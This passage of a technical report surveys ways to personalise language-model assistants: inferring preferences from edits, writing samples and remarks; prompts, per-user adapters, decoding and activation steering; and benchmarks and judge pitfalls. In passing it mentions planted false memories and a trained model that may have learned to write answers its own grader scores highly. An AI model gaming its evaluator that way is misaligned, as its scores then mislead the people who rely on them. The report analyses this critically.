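CIPHER cut the editing by just under a third for summaries and by about two thirds for emails, or 73% with a different way of comparing documents. It still required much more editing than using the true preference did.

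The user in these tests was GPT-4 with a list of preferences, and real people edit differently. Gröner and Chiou (2026), in *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task*, ran a simpler version with 30 people, who edited summaries for either children or busy managers. Only one of two learning methods improved over ten summaries, and all eight people in that group had mostly cut sentences, possibly because they were tired. The edited texts for children averaged 88 tokens, compared with 157 when GPT-4o simulated the user. In one case, the model wrote a correct note that the user had shortened the summary a lot, but later summaries didn't get shorter because the note didn't include the length.

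Edits can also mislead. Changing a date doesn't reveal a style preference, so *DoubleAgents* (2025), a system that drafts emails among other things, has its model ignore such edits. Some users fix only one or two of the things that bother them. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (2026) simulates them as "weak users" and concludes that the system learns from them more slowly.

An untouched draft is weak evidence that the user liked it, though CIPHER treats it as confirmation. In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), writers were supposed to edit an AI's paragraph until it reflected their own opinion, but they made fewer and smaller edits than the researchers had expected. Some may have been happy with the text, while others may have settled for it.

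### Writing samples

A sample of the user's own writing avoids this problem, because the assistant's draft hasn't influenced it. If she has old emails to share, it also costs her almost no effort. Aroca-Ouellette, Mackraz and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning LLMs by Predicting Preferences from User Writing Samples*, developed a method called PROSE that infers a description from such samples and then tests it:

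1. PROSE retrieves up to three relevant earlier samples and combines the preferences it inferred from them into a description.
2. The model does the same writing task as the user, following this description.
3. The model compares its text with the user's and revises the description to reduce the difference. It then writes a new text from the revised description and compares again, for up to five rounds.
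4. PROSE splits the descriptions into single preferences, such as "use emojis". A language model scores how well each relevant sample supports each preference, from −2 to 2, and PROSE drops those with a low average.

The researchers tested PROSE with four language models on PLUME, a benchmark they built to fix problems in PRELUDE. GPT-4o again played the users, with five samples for each. On a scale where 0 is the result with no information about the user and 100 is the result with the true preferences, CIPHER scored about 40 and PROSE about 73. The paper reports this difference as a 33% improvement.

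Better prompts account for 21 of the 33 points gained, since a version equivalent to CIPHER but with PROSE's prompts scored about 61. The new steps account for the other 12. Dropping unsupported preferences added less than 2 points. PROSE produced better writing, but its descriptions of the user's preferences were barely closer to the text that defined them. An LLM judge, a language model that scores other models' output, rated their similarity to the true preferences at 1.49 for PROSE and 1.46 for CIPHER, while the true preferences themselves scored 3.87.

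Putting the samples in the prompt, without inferring anything, scored about 84 on average. PROSE scored slightly higher than this only with GPT-4o, the strongest of the four models. Combining the two scored 88, and in a test with 16 people the combination beat the samples alone in 69.4% of comparisons and CIPHER in 91.8%. One advantage of the description is that the user can read and change it. It also uses about a tenth as many prompt tokens as the samples when the assistant writes, although learning it took about six times as many tokens as the single-step version.

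Writing samples show how a person writes, but she may prefer to read answers in a different style. Someone who sends chatty emails to her friends may want her assistant to be brief.

### Remarks in conversation

Remarks take no extra effort from the user, and they often give a reason. "That place was so loud I lost my voice" is more informative than a low rating. But a remark may apply only to one evening, or reflect somebody else's taste.

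Language models also pick up on cues that the user never meant to give. *Implicit Personalization in Language Models* (Jin, Heil and colleagues, 2024) uses the example "What color is a football?" The American spelling suggests a brown ball, while "colour" suggests a black and white one. The paper defines implicit personalisation as a model guessing a user's background from the way she asks and changing its answer to match. All seven models tested gave somewhat different answers to questions in American and British spelling, with average similarity scores of 83% to 85%. A model can also give different answers to an identical prompt, so the scores alone don't show how much of the difference was due to spelling.

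Here the guess helps if it's right. An American living in London might get the wrong ball, but she can easily correct it.

### How wrong inferences show up

An assistant can mistake a one-off purchase for a lasting preference. For example, a man buys a pram for his sister, and for months his assistant suggests restaurants with high chairs. When this happens, the same detail keeps appearing in answers to unrelated questions. PROSE should catch some of these errors, because it checks preferences against several samples and drops those that only one supports. This check would be dangerous for hard constraints such as allergies, which a user may mention only once.

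A model may answer from a stereotype, giving the user what people like her supposedly want when nothing she said supports it. For example, a woman who asks about cars may read mostly about colours and safety, and a 70-year-old who asks about phones may be shown only phones with large buttons. The clearest way to detect this is to ask the same question with a different cue, such as the user's gender or age, and compare the answers.

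Jin and colleagues tested how the dialect of a prompt affects the quality of a model's essays. They had GPT-4 rewrite 518 essay prompts in African-American English and in an imitation of a second-language learner's English, then used an automated scorer to rate the essays that models wrote in response. They conclude that quality differed only for Alpaca, an early open model. But their results table shows much smaller differences that pass their significance threshold for five of the other six models, including GPT-4. The imitations were crude, with spellings such as "peopls", so the size of the effect for real speakers is uncertain.

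Stereotyping can extend to beliefs. When a user stated a false belief, such as that the earth is flat, GPT-4's accuracy on a separate question fell about 7 points, from 89%. CAPE uses a milder form of the same reasoning when it infers that someone who likes detail also likes worked examples. But it can check that guess with the user, who can correct it more easily if it is visible.

**A preference that has changed.** A user gave up meat in January, and in March her assistant still recommends steakhouses. The typical sign is that she has to make the same correction repeatedly. Giving recent evidence more weight helps, but it also makes the assistant quicker to learn from a passing mood, or from a false memory that somebody else has planted. *CAPTURE* (2026) studies how to tell a real change from a planted one, and derives a rule for when to check with the user: ask if

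chance of deciding wrongly > cost of asking + chance that the answer is wrong,

with the cost measured as a fraction of the harm from one wrong decision. If the assistant has a 30% chance of being wrong, asking costs 0.1 and answers are wrong 5% of the time, it should ask, because 0.30 is more than 0.15. The paper says that this is a mathematical result and not evidence about how accurate real answers are.

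If the two diners share an account, the assistant may average their weights on cheapness, 0.6 and 0.8, to get 0.7. It will then always recommend A, the cheap and loud restaurant, to both of them, although only he prefers it. A system that gives more weight to recent evidence may instead switch back and forth between answers as each person undoes the other's corrections.

The closest evidence on two people sharing an assistant comes from PRELUDE, where summaries needed more editing when one description of preferences covered documents with conflicting preferences than when the assistant learned nothing. CIPHER's lookup of similar documents would help if one person only wrote work emails and the other only summarised news. It wouldn't help when both ask where to eat, so the assistant would need separate profiles or would have to ask which person is using it.

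## Choosing a method: prompts, training, decoding or activations

Suppose an assistant has worked out that a user likes quiet restaurants and will pay somewhat more for them. A developer can fit the assistant's answers to this preference by changing the text the model reads, its weights, its logits or its activations. The right method depends on who runs the model, how much evidence there is about the user, and whether anyone can put the preference into words.

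### Prompts and memory

The simplest method is to put a standing instruction, such as "I like quiet restaurants", in the prompt of every conversation. Software can also add information from the user's history to the prompt. It can search for past items that resemble the new request and paste them in (retrieval), or have a language model summarise the history as a written profile. CIPHER and PROSE both learn such profiles.

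Memory extends this across conversations. The software usually stores a note or an old conversation outside the model and later adds some of it to the prompt alongside the new request. The model's weights don't change.

Prompting needs as little as one sentence of data from the user. It works on closed models as well as open ones, as Pan, Li and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Survey on Training-free Alignment of Large Language Models*. The user can also read the prompt and correct it. The main drawback is that the model has to process the prompt again with every request.

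That cost can be large. Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Instant Personalized Large Language Model Adaptation via Hypernetwork*, compared several methods on LaMP, a benchmark built from real people's records. Its tasks include guessing which tag a person gave a film, predicting the stars in a review and writing a headline the way a particular journalist would. With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the prompt-based methods did as follows on the three classification tasks:

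| What the prompt contained | Average accuracy | Time per request |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the user | 50.5% | 32 ms |
| Two retrieved items | 50.7% | 45 ms |
| A written profile | 56.5% | 67 ms |
| The full history | 57.5% | 462 ms |

The profile gave most of the benefit of the full history in about a seventh of the time. Retrieval barely helped, though it used simple word matching and only two items. Word matching would also miss details relevant to the restaurant question. For example, a search for "dinner" wouldn't find a remark that a concert gave the user a headache.

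Prompts suit preferences that someone can state, especially those that change often, since the user can edit the prompt. They are less suited to matters of degree, because a model may not treat requests such as "somewhat quieter" and "a good deal quieter" as evenly spaced points on a scale.

### Training an adapter for one user

Training puts the preference into the weights. Retraining a whole model for each person would be absurdly expensive, so researchers train a small add-on called an adapter and leave the original weights alone. Tan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Democratizing Large Language Models via Personalized Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning*, gave each user an adapter of her own, a method they call One PEFT Per User, or OPPU. (PEFT is parameter-efficient fine-tuning, the general name for training only a small number of parameters.)

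The usual adapter is a LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. Take one weight matrix *W* with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, which makes nearly 16.8 million numbers. LoRA replaces it with

*W* + *BA*,

where *B* has 4,096 rows and 8 columns, and *A* has 8 rows and 4,096 columns. Training changes only *A* and *B*, which have 65,536 numbers between them. OPPU adapts two matrices in each layer, so a model with 32 layers needs 64 such pairs, or about 4.19 million numbers per user.

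For film tags, the procedure is:

1. Train the model on film tags from other users, so that it learns the task, and then freeze its weights.
2. Attach a fresh adapter for the new user.
3. Go through her history. For each film she has tagged, show the model the description and adjust *A* and *B* to lower −log *p*(her tag | description). This loss is small when the model gives her actual tag a high probability.
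4. When she asks about a new film, load her adapter and run the model as usual, with or without retrieved items in the prompt.

Where the history contains only text, such as old tweets, step 3 trains the model to predict each next token of that text instead.

Tan, Zeng and colleagues tested OPPU with Llama 2 7B on the 100 most active users for each task, whose histories averaged between 56 and 960 items. Accuracy on film tags was 47.8% with no personalisation, 60.0% with an adapter, 62.2% with four retrieved items and 64.5% with both. The adapter alone was therefore less accurate than a slightly longer prompt, and improved on it only when the two were combined. For review stars, the average error fell from 0.223 to 0.179, but the set had only 112 reviews, so the total error fell from 25 stars to 20.

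The better argument for an adapter is that it still helps when a new request doesn't resemble the user's old ones. To test this, the researchers kept only the 100 least relevant items in each user's history. On a task about which paper a researcher would cite, accuracy with one retrieved item fell from 65.9%, the same as with no personalisation, to 62.6%. With the adapter it stayed at 68.3%. An adapter can learn a habit that runs through the whole history, whereas retrieval depends on finding the right example.

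Training 100 adapters one after another took between 12 minutes and 12 hours on a server with three graphics cards, or roughly 7 seconds to 7 minutes per user. Stored at two bytes per number, each adapter takes up about 8 megabytes, so a million users would need about 8 terabytes. The developer also needs access to the model's weights and must retrain an adapter when its user's tastes change. Users can't read their adapters or delete a single preference from them.

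### Sharing the cost between users

Tan and colleagues (2025) remove the training step for new users by training a second network, called a hypernetwork, on many other people's data. The hypernetwork takes a user's profile and produces the adapter in a single pass, 33 times faster than OPPU. Average accuracy was 58.0%, compared with 56.8% for OPPU and 57.5% for the full history in the prompt. These differences are small, so speed is a better reason to choose an adapter. A request took about 40 milliseconds with a generated adapter and 462 with the full history. Variety among the training users improved the results more than the number of users did.

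An adapter can look more personal than it is, because it may have learned the task rather than the user's preferences. *LoRA-generating hypernetworks for efficient on-device LLM generative personalization* (2026) guards against this by using a single adapter trained on all users as the baseline that a personal method should beat.

Sui, Malla and colleagues (2026), in *Does Every User Need a Private LoRA?*, measured how much users' personal adapters have in common. They took separately trained adapters from one group of users and found 32 common directions, 0.8% of the number available. Those directions captured 54% to 68% of the squared size of the changes in other users' adapters, while random directions captured under 1%. A developer could therefore store most of what each adapter contained once for all users.

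LINEUP learns a shared bank of adapter parts, picks a mixture of them for each user and request, and then fits eight numbers to the individual instead of 4.19 million. The shared parts still need training data from many people. LINEUP came first on all 12 measures across six LaMP tasks, and its root-mean-square error on review star ratings was 11.4% lower than the best competitor's. The tests treat each task separately, so they don't cover a user who asks for a restaurant and then for help with an email.

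### Reward models and merged models

Some training methods use choices between answers instead of a history of finished work. Variational preference learning gives the reward model a vector *z* that represents the user, so the score for an answer *a* to a prompt *x* changes from *r*(*x*, *a*) to *r*(*x*, *a*, *z*). It infers *z* for each user and also feeds it to the language model. PAL, another framework, also accounts for individual differences in alignment instead of averaging across people.

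This addresses the earlier 60/40 split between users who prefer short answers and those who prefer long ones, because the short answer can now score higher than the long one for the 60 and lower for the 40. The developer needs choices from many users to learn what different values of *z* mean, plus some from the new user to estimate her value. This approach fits a service that already collects such choices.

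Personalized Soups, a 2023 method, trains a separate model for each preference and then merges their weights. In its simplest form, merging is a weighted average. A user who wants concise and funny answers in equal measure would get

*W* = 0.5 *W*(concise) + 0.5 *W*(funny).

Six preferences that users can switch on or off make 64 combinations, but the developer needs to train only six models, one per preference, and average the ones that match a user's choices. This method suits common preferences that many users will combine. It won't help with a taste that only one person has, and averaging a concise model with a funny one isn't guaranteed to produce a model that is both.

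### Context Steering

Decoding methods leave the weights alone and change the scores for the next token. He, Pandey and colleagues (2024), in *Context Steering*, run the model twice at each step, once with a sentence about the user and once without it. The difference between the two logits shows how much the sentence matters for each token, and the method adds a multiple of that difference:

new logit = logit with context + λ × (logit with context − logit without context).

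In the earlier answer that begins "Tonight I would go somewhere", "cheap" had a logit of 2 and "quiet" a logit of 1. If the context "I lost my voice at the last place" changes these logits to 1.5 and 2, it has lowered "cheap" by 0.5 and raised "quiet" by 1.

| λ | Logit of "cheap" | Logit of "quiet" | Probability of "quiet" |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 27% |
| −0.5 | 1.75 | 1.5 | 44% |
| 0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 62% |
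| 1 | 1.0 | 3.0 | 88% |
| 3 | 0.0 | 5.0 | 99% |

Setting λ to 0 gives the same result as an ordinary prompt that includes the context, and setting it to −1 removes the context's influence. Values in between are useful when a model gives too much weight to something the user said.

He and colleagues tested this with Llama 2 7B and 15 people, who each rated 70 answers for how personalised they were. The requests had the form "I like comedy movies, tell me about Blade Runner 2049", with the genre and the film deliberately mismatched. Ratings rose with the steering strength λ (the rank correlation was 0.67), but it isn't clear that the answers got better. At the highest strength in the paper's example, the model described Jared Leto's "over-the-top and campy" delivery as comic relief. A comedy fan who chose the film on that basis would probably be disappointed. The raters were also judging answers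 for an imaginary fan of the genre, not for themselves.

In a separate test of factual questions, the loss was at most 4.6% at λ = 3. The method tends to have numerical problems when λ is about 4 or higher. It roughly doubles the computation and needs access to the model's token probabilities, which some commercial interfaces provide. The researchers don't know how well it handles long inputs, or how to make two pieces of context affect different parts of an answer. It is most suitable when a preference is already in words, but putting it in the prompt affects the answer too much or too little.

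### A small classifier beside the model

Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *CLIPer*, change the scores with a separate classifier. As the main model writes, the classifier estimates how well each possible next token would fit a preference such as "playful". The method then reweights the main model's probabilities:

new probability ∝ model's probability × (classifier's probability of the preference)^α.

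The symbol ∝ means that the results must be rescaled to add up to 1. In the restaurant example, the model gives "cheap" a probability of 73% and "quiet" 27%. The classifier might put the chance that the text suits someone who likes quiet at 0.2 if the next word is "cheap" and 0.8 if it is "quiet". With α at 0.8, the value used in the paper's tests of single preferences, the probability of "quiet" then rises to 53%. For several preferences, the method multiplies by one such factor for each, which assumes that the preferences are independent.

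The classifier has 160 million parameters, compared with the main model's 7 billion, and it scores the whole vocabulary in one pass, so it adds little computation at inference. Su and colleagues trained it on texts selected with a reward model as good examples of six styles: elementary, PhD-level, concise, verbose, playful and harsh.

CLIPer won 83.4% of comparisons against the same model with no personalisation. Against a prompt that asked for the style, it won 53.0% with one preference, 50.5% with two and 53.2% with three, which is close to a draw. Six PhD students favoured it more clearly, in 65.3% of comparisons, but they saw 50 questions and only one combination of styles. The paper argues that the method is really for preferences people can't put into a prompt. That may be right, but all six styles in the tests were easy to put into a prompt, and a new style would require a set of example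 texts.

The same experiments give some idea of how well merging works. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, models trained for a single preference beat CLIPer about 59% of the time. Merged models won about 53% of the time for pairs of preferences and 44% for sets of three. When the judge was instead the reward model used to select CLIPer's training texts, CLIPer came out ahead throughout, as one would expect.

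### Suppressing the "preference heads"

Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Heads in Large Language Models*, use nearly the same formula as Context Steering but compare the model with a damaged copy of itself. An attention head is a component within a layer that carries information from earlier tokens to the current one. The researchers suspected that a few heads do most of the work of fitting an answer to a user's profile. Their method, Differential Preference Steering, finds and uses them like this:

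1. Switch off one head and measure how much less probable the user's real text becomes, given her profile. The average drop over many examples is the head's score.
2. Repeat for every head and keep the highest-scoring ones as the preference heads.
3. At each step of writing, compute the logits with the whole model and again with those heads suppressed.
4. Combine them as (1 + γ) × whole − γ × suppressed, where γ sets the strength.

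Only a few heads scored highly, and they mostly differed between users, so the method groups similar users and finds heads for each group. Replacing the chosen heads with random ones made the results worse, which suggests that the choice of heads matters.

The benefits for users are less clear. On LaMP's film tags, the method's accuracy with a Qwen model was 39.0%, against 24.1% for the best of three other decoding methods. On titles for scholarly papers, however, it came last of the four with all three models tested. According to the text, it had the lowest error on review stars, but in the results table another method has a lower error for both models. In a blind comparison of 100 headlines, people preferred it in 40% of cases and preferred a method that contrasts outputs with and without context in 34%, a gap that could easily be chance. The benchmark tables don't include a plain prompt,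 so they don't show whether the method works better than simply giving the model the profile.

Zhang and colleagues estimate that the method adds only 2% to 6% to the computation, because both versions share the work of reading the prompt. This assumes a 32-token answer. For an answer as long as the prompt, the same arithmetic gives about 50%. The method also needs access to the model's internals, so it can't run on a closed model. For now, it is more useful to researchers studying where personalisation happens than to someone building an assistant.

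### Activations

Activation steering adds a vector to the model's activations, multiplied by a steering strength that can be raised, lowered or made negative. It needs no second run of the model and no change to the weights. If many users share a vector for, say, cheap versus luxurious, each of them needs only one number for that preference. The developer must have contrasting examples from which to make the vector and must be able to change activations during generation, which in practice means running the model. *SteerX* (Zhao, Yan and colleagues, 2025) describes a version for individuals, which contrasts a user's own writing with neutral answers to the same requests. The paper also counts Context Steering as activation steering, but that method changes logits, so this report groups it with decoding. The boundary with training isn't sharp either, since LINEUP's eight numbers set a correction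 that the software adds to the activations. Steering makes most sense for a preference that comes in degrees, recurs across many users and is easier to set as a number than to describe. A vector is no more readable than an adapter, and too high a strength can spoil the text, so somebody has to find the strengths that work.

### Comparing the four

A developer who builds on a closed model can use prompts, and perhaps Context Steering if the interface returns token probabilities. With an open model, a prompt is still the sensible place to start, because it takes very little effort to try and the other methods often haven't beaten it by much. The methods also combine well, as OPPU's results with retrieval show. An allergy should be in the prompt whichever method handles the softer preferences, and the software should still check the finished answer against it.

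| | Prompts and memory | Training | Decoding | Activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Data** | One sentence, or past conversations | Dozens to hundreds of the user's past examples, or choices by many users | A sentence about the user, or example texts for each preference | Contrasting examples for each preference |
| **Access** | Any chatbot | The weights | Token probabilities; internals for preference heads | The activations during generation |
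| **Cost per user** | Extra text to process with every request | About 8 MB and up to several minutes of training for a private adapter; much less with shared parts | A second run of the model for each token, or a small classifier | One vector, or one number for each shared vector |
| **Can the user read it?** | Yes, if the assistant shows the stored text | No | The sentence, but not the changes to the scores | The strength, but not the vector |
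| **Undoing it** | Edit or delete the text | Unload the adapter; removing a single preference means retraining | Remove the context or switch off the adjustment | Set the strength to zero |

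## Testing whether answers fit the person

A developer should decide how to test personalised answers before building anything, because a test chosen afterwards tends to favour whatever she built. Suppose she tries 20 settings on 250 questions each, and every setting would be right half the time in the long run. If the results are independent, the best setting will score about 56% by chance. She can reduce this risk by fixing the users, questions, measure and passing score in advance, and by keeping some users aside for a single final test.

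*Reglos* (Yang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a memory system whose code an AI agent keeps rewriting. The researchers worried that a change tested only on the failures it targets might fix those failures without helping elsewhere. After freezing the design, they used one set of users to choose any further change, then scored it once on users the agent had never seen.

### Three questions about one answer

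The developer also has to decide what counts as success. An answer can be tested for whether it shows the intended trait, whether it suits this user, and whether it is still a good answer. The woman in the restaurant example cares about price as well as quiet, and should go to restaurant B. An answer that describes a hushed place at three times the price clearly shows the trait "quiet" but doesn't suit her. One that gives only B's name and address suits her without mentioning noise. An answer that praises B's peaceful dining room is useless if B is closed tonight.

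Automatic measures mostly deal with the first question, because a program can read the text but can't go to dinner as her.

### What the measures compute

**Reference similarity** compares an answer with example texts from each end of a scale. Bo and colleagues used 700 to 900 positive Yelp reviews of expensive places and a similar number for cheap ones. A language model turned each review into a vector, and they averaged the vectors in each set. The score is

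effect = cos(answer, average luxury review) − cos(answer, average budget review),

where cos is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. An answer with similarities of 0.62 and 0.48 scores 0.14, and one that is equally close to both ends scores 0. The measure is cheap and shows degrees, but it only detects resemblance. If reviews of expensive restaurants mention steak more often, a cheap steakhouse may look luxurious.

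A garbled string of luxury words could also score well. Bo and colleagues therefore adjust the effect for perplexity, which measures how hard a text is for a model to predict. If the model gave every token a probability of one in ten, the perplexity would be 10. Garbled text usually has high perplexity, but a phrase repeated many times is easy to predict and may still score well.

**Trait expression and coherence** are scores from 0 to 100 given by an LLM judge. In *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026) had GPT-4.1-mini rate how strongly a text showed a trait and, separately, how well it held together. They required a coherence score of 75, while other researchers generally accept 50. An answer that scores 85 for expression and 60 for coherence would pass at 50 but fail at 75, so the strength at which steering stops working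 depends partly on the threshold researchers choose. A high coherence score also doesn't necessarily mean an answer is correct, since a fluent recommendation of a closed restaurant could score 95.

**Per-preference match** is the main measure in PLUME, the writing benchmark from Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues. An LLM judge scores how clearly the text shows each of the user's true preferences, from −2 (clearly contradicts it) to 2 (clearly exhibits it), and the scores are averaged. One PLUME user wants forum posts summarised with headers, rhetorical questions and words in capitals, in the style of a tweet. If a summary gets 2, 1, −1 and 0 for these, its match is

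(2 + 1 − 1 + 0) / 4 = 0.5.

A summary that scores 2, 2, −2 and 0 also averages 0.5, even though it flatly contradicts one of the preferences. Such a contradiction may be acceptable for a soft preference, but not for an allergy. The average also gives every preference the same weight, unlike the formula for the two diners.

To choose this measure, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues gave writing agents different subsets of each user's true preferences and checked which scores improved as the agents knew more. The chosen measure had a correlation of 0.73 with a judge's rating of how close each subset was to the full list. Edit distance, the measure used in PRELUDE, should have fallen sharply as the agents knew more, but its correlation was only −0.11, because two people with identical tastes can still choose different words. However, LLM judges produced both sets of scores behind the 0.73 correlation,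 so some of it may reflect habits that the judges share.

### LaMP, PrefEval and PLUME

In LaMP, the model sees things a person has written or labelled and must predict what that person did with a new item, such as which tag they gave a film. *PersonaMem-v2* (Jiang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) criticises LaMP for covering only seven tasks. The strongest results described earlier, an average of 58.0% for generated adapters in 2025 and LINEUP's first places in 2026, cover different tasks, so there is no single best score. LaMP's main strength is that real people supplied the correct answers, but predicting a film tag is very different from writing an answer that the person would like.

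PrefEval is closer to how people use an assistant. The model receives a conversation of up to 100,000 tokens in which the user reveals preferences, and must recognise and follow them when answering later requests. The benchmark covers 3,000 preferences on 20 topics, and users reveal some preferences only through the options they choose. Users' preferences never change, though, so PrefEval can't test whether an assistant stops recommending steakhouses after a user stops eating meat.

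In PLUME, a model gets up to five samples of a simulated user's writing and has to write the next email or summary in the same style. The average match score was −1.00 with no information about the user and 1.83 with the true preferences. The best 2025 result, 1.49, came from giving the model both the samples and the preference descriptions inferred by PROSE. In 2026, Subbiah and colleagues used PLUME's tasks to test steering vectors for known preferences, so their results aren't comparable with those of methods that have to infer the preferences.

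### PersonaMem and its successors

*Know Me, Respond to Me* (Jiang, Hao and colleagues, April 2025) introduced the original PersonaMem, which gives the model a simulated user's past conversations, up to about a million tokens. The model must pick the best of four replies to a new message, where the wrong replies rely on outdated or irrelevant facts. The leading models scored about 52% at the time, compared with 25% for guessing. *All-in-One Memory* (2026) has since reported 69.2% for its own memory system. There may be less room for improvement than the remaining 31 points suggest, because when three annotators checked 90 of the questions, their judgements supported the official answer as the best reply only 90.0% of the time.

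PersonaMem-v2, from December 2025, hides preferences inside everyday tasks, such as a request to polish an email that mentions what the user eats. It has 1,000 simulated users and again gives the model four replies to choose from. OpenAI's models scored 37% to 48% at launch, and a small model that was trained for the task and kept running notes on each user reached 55.2%.

The highest score since then is 67.7%, which Yang and colleagues reported in November 2026 for their company's own system. They also tested simpler approaches:

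| What the model could use | Qwen3.8-27B | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the user | 40.0% | 30.6% |
| The recent history, up to 400,000 characters | 49.3% | 44.6% |
| Passages found by searching the history | 53.3% | 50.6% |
| Reglos | 67.7% | 62.1% |

The first row is surprising because Qwen got 40.0% without any information about the user, even though the benchmark's designers tried to remove questions that a model could answer that way. The wording of some options may reveal the right answer, and on some questions a reply that mentions nothing personal may be correct. Reglos gained 27.7 points over this baseline with Qwen and 31.5 with Luna, so the model with the lower score benefited more from the user's history.

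Reglos's lead over other memory systems also comes mostly from leaving out information when it should. It scored 88.1% on questions involving sensitive information, while the others scored 42.9% to 47.6%. It led on four of the five ordinary types of preference, by 8.4 points for therapy background and 0.4 to 3.5 points for the other three, and was slightly behind on health conditions. Leaving things out is valuable, but a developer who wants better restaurant tips shouldn't expect a 14-point improvement. More elaborate memory isn't always better, either. *Memory Tax* (2026) reports 48.7% for plain search on a subset of the same benchmark, compared with 48.4% and 42.1% for two trained memory systems.

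Multiple-choice answers are easier to score than written ones, but choosing an answer is a different skill from writing one. Reglos looks up evidence for each of the four replies, which a chatbot can't do unless it first drafts several answers. When Jiang and colleagues trained their small model only on PersonaMem-v2's multiple-choice questions, it did 13.1% worse on written answers.

*PersonaMem-v3* (Jiang, Yuan and colleagues, August 2026) moved to open-ended tasks. The model sees about 400,000 tokens of activity across simulated social media, chatbots and a calendar. It must answer questions, rank posts, reply to friends and sometimes keep quiet. Claude Opus 4.8, working through a coding agent, had the best overall score at 53.7%. But on ordinary personalised chatbot answers it scored 48.9%, while GPT-5.5 with written memory scored 57.7% despite coming sixth of eight overall. The overall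 score is therefore not enough for choosing a model for an assistant, and the score on the relevant task matters too.

For ranking posts, the correct answer is a post that the user engaged with soon afterwards, so no judge is needed. The best score was 35.3 out of 100. But each "user" is a sample from the pooled activity of about ten real people, and GPT-5.5 invented the user's biography and writing voice. The clicks are realistic, but there is no real person behind each user who could judge whether an answer suits them. *SocialPersona* (2026) instead combines real users' data with preferences revealed by their behaviour.

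### Swapping users' profiles

A personalised answer can score better for reasons unrelated to the person, such as being longer, warmer or more detailed. The shuffled-user control tests for this by giving the assistant another user's profile and scoring the answer against the original user's preferences. Suppose generic answers score 60, answers with the right profile 75, and answers with someone else's profile 74. Then 14 of the 15 points gained come from something any profile would supply, and only one comes from knowing the user.

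*VISTA* (Xu, Adams and colleagues, 2026), a study of steering models with people's survey answers, uses this control and a second one, which replaces the user's profile with a population average. The two give different results in the earlier example, where 60 people in 100 want short answers and 40 want long ones. With a perfect personal profile, the assistant satisfies all 100. With the average profile, it gives everyone a short answer and satisfies 60. With a shuffled profile, taken from a randomly chosen person, it satisfies only 52, because it sometimes gives a long answer to someone who wants a short one. The gain from personalisation is therefore 48 points over the shuffled profile but only 40 over the average one. Developers should report both gains, since a real assistant without a user's profile would fall back on the average rather than on a random person's profile.

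Swapping users' profiles tests whether answers fit the person only if the users have different preferences. If everyone in the test likes quiet restaurants, a swap won't lower the score, even if the assistant has understood each person perfectly.

The score can also fall after a profile swap because the assistant relies on stereotypes. In the PersonaMem-v2 tests, models were right 48.9% of the time about preferences that fit a stereotype of the user and 33.0% of the time about those that went against it. An assistant that guessed from age and gender alone would score lower if a student's and a pensioner's profiles were swapped, so it would appear to know them as individuals. Swapping profiles between two pensioners of the same gender and similar income is a harder and more useful test.

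### What LLM judges reward

A judge that rates how clearly a text shows a trait cannot mark it down for showing too much of it. If a user likes the occasional emoji, a summary with one in every sentence still "clearly exhibits" her preference and can get the full 2 points. PLUME makes this more likely because it uses preferences chosen because models don't follow them by default, such as archaic language or the style of an old radio broadcast. Differences are then easy to measure, but most people's tastes are subtler. The Context Steering study had a similar problem with human raters, who gave higher marks for personalisation as the steering got stronger, whether or not the answers improved.

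One way to test fit is to score how far an answer is from the level the user wants. If she wants a playfulness of 40 out of 100, an answer rated 45 should score better than one rated 95. This requires a judge whose middle scores reflect moderate levels of playfulness, which researchers would have to check against human ratings.

Some tests also count any mention of a preference as a success. In one example from the original PersonaMem, a user who now prefers Mediterranean food says she went to an Italian restaurant yesterday. The model reply is that this is nice to hear, but that it thought she preferred Mediterranean food now. Many people would find that irritating. PersonaMem-v3 instead counts remarks like "I know you like X" as outright failures. An assistant could therefore score better on the original by learning a habit that PersonaMem-v3 penalises.

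The judge may also be too closely related to the model it scores. GPT-5 wrote and filtered PersonaMem-v2's conversations and questions. Three copies of GPT-5-Chat scored the written answers and also supplied part of the reward when Jiang and colleagues trained their small model. The trained model with notes scored 60.7% on written answers and 55.2% on multiple choice. It may have scored higher on written answers because it is better at writing, or because it learned to produce answers that GPT-5-Chat scores highly. Having another company's model and a panel of people score the same answers would help show which explanation is right.

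Checks against people have so far been narrow. Subbiah and colleagues report that their judge of trait expression had agreed well with people on evil, sycophancy and hallucination, but they applied it to 36 vectors for writing style, where that agreement may not hold. In the tests of PROSE and CLIPer, people agreed with the judges about which method was better, though the six students in the CLIPer study saw a different set of questions and favoured CLIPer more clearly than the judge did. This overall agreement doesn't show how often a judge and a person agree about the same answer, and the raters were judging styles assigned to somebody else.

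### Simulated users and real ones

A simulated user typically applies a fixed list of preferences every time. People are less consistent, as the casino experiment showed when players chose one bet and then put a higher price on the other. Some benchmarks add noise to imitate this. Xu and colleagues used simulated diners who choose between dishes with enough randomness that even a method that knew their exact tastes would be right only 66% of the time. A score of 63% is therefore close to the best possible on that test, though it would be poor with perfectly consistent users. PERMA, a benchmark described in *Learning What to Share and What to Personalize* (2026), adds noise within conversations for the same reason.

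Random noise is less of a problem than real inconsistency because it averages out over enough choices. Asking for a price instead of a choice shifted most of the gamblers in the same direction, so an assistant that learned only from prices would stay wrong about their choices however much data it had.

With real users, a developer can estimate the highest accuracy an assistant could reach by asking some questions twice. If a user picks one of two options with a probability of 0.8 each time, her two answers will match 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time, and the best possible prediction will be right 80% of the time. An assistant that predicts her choice correctly 78% of the time therefore has little room to improve.

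Simulated users can also want different things than real people do. In Gröner and Chiou's comparison, a system tuned to satisfy the simulated user would have written summaries for children that were nearly twice as long as the real users wanted.

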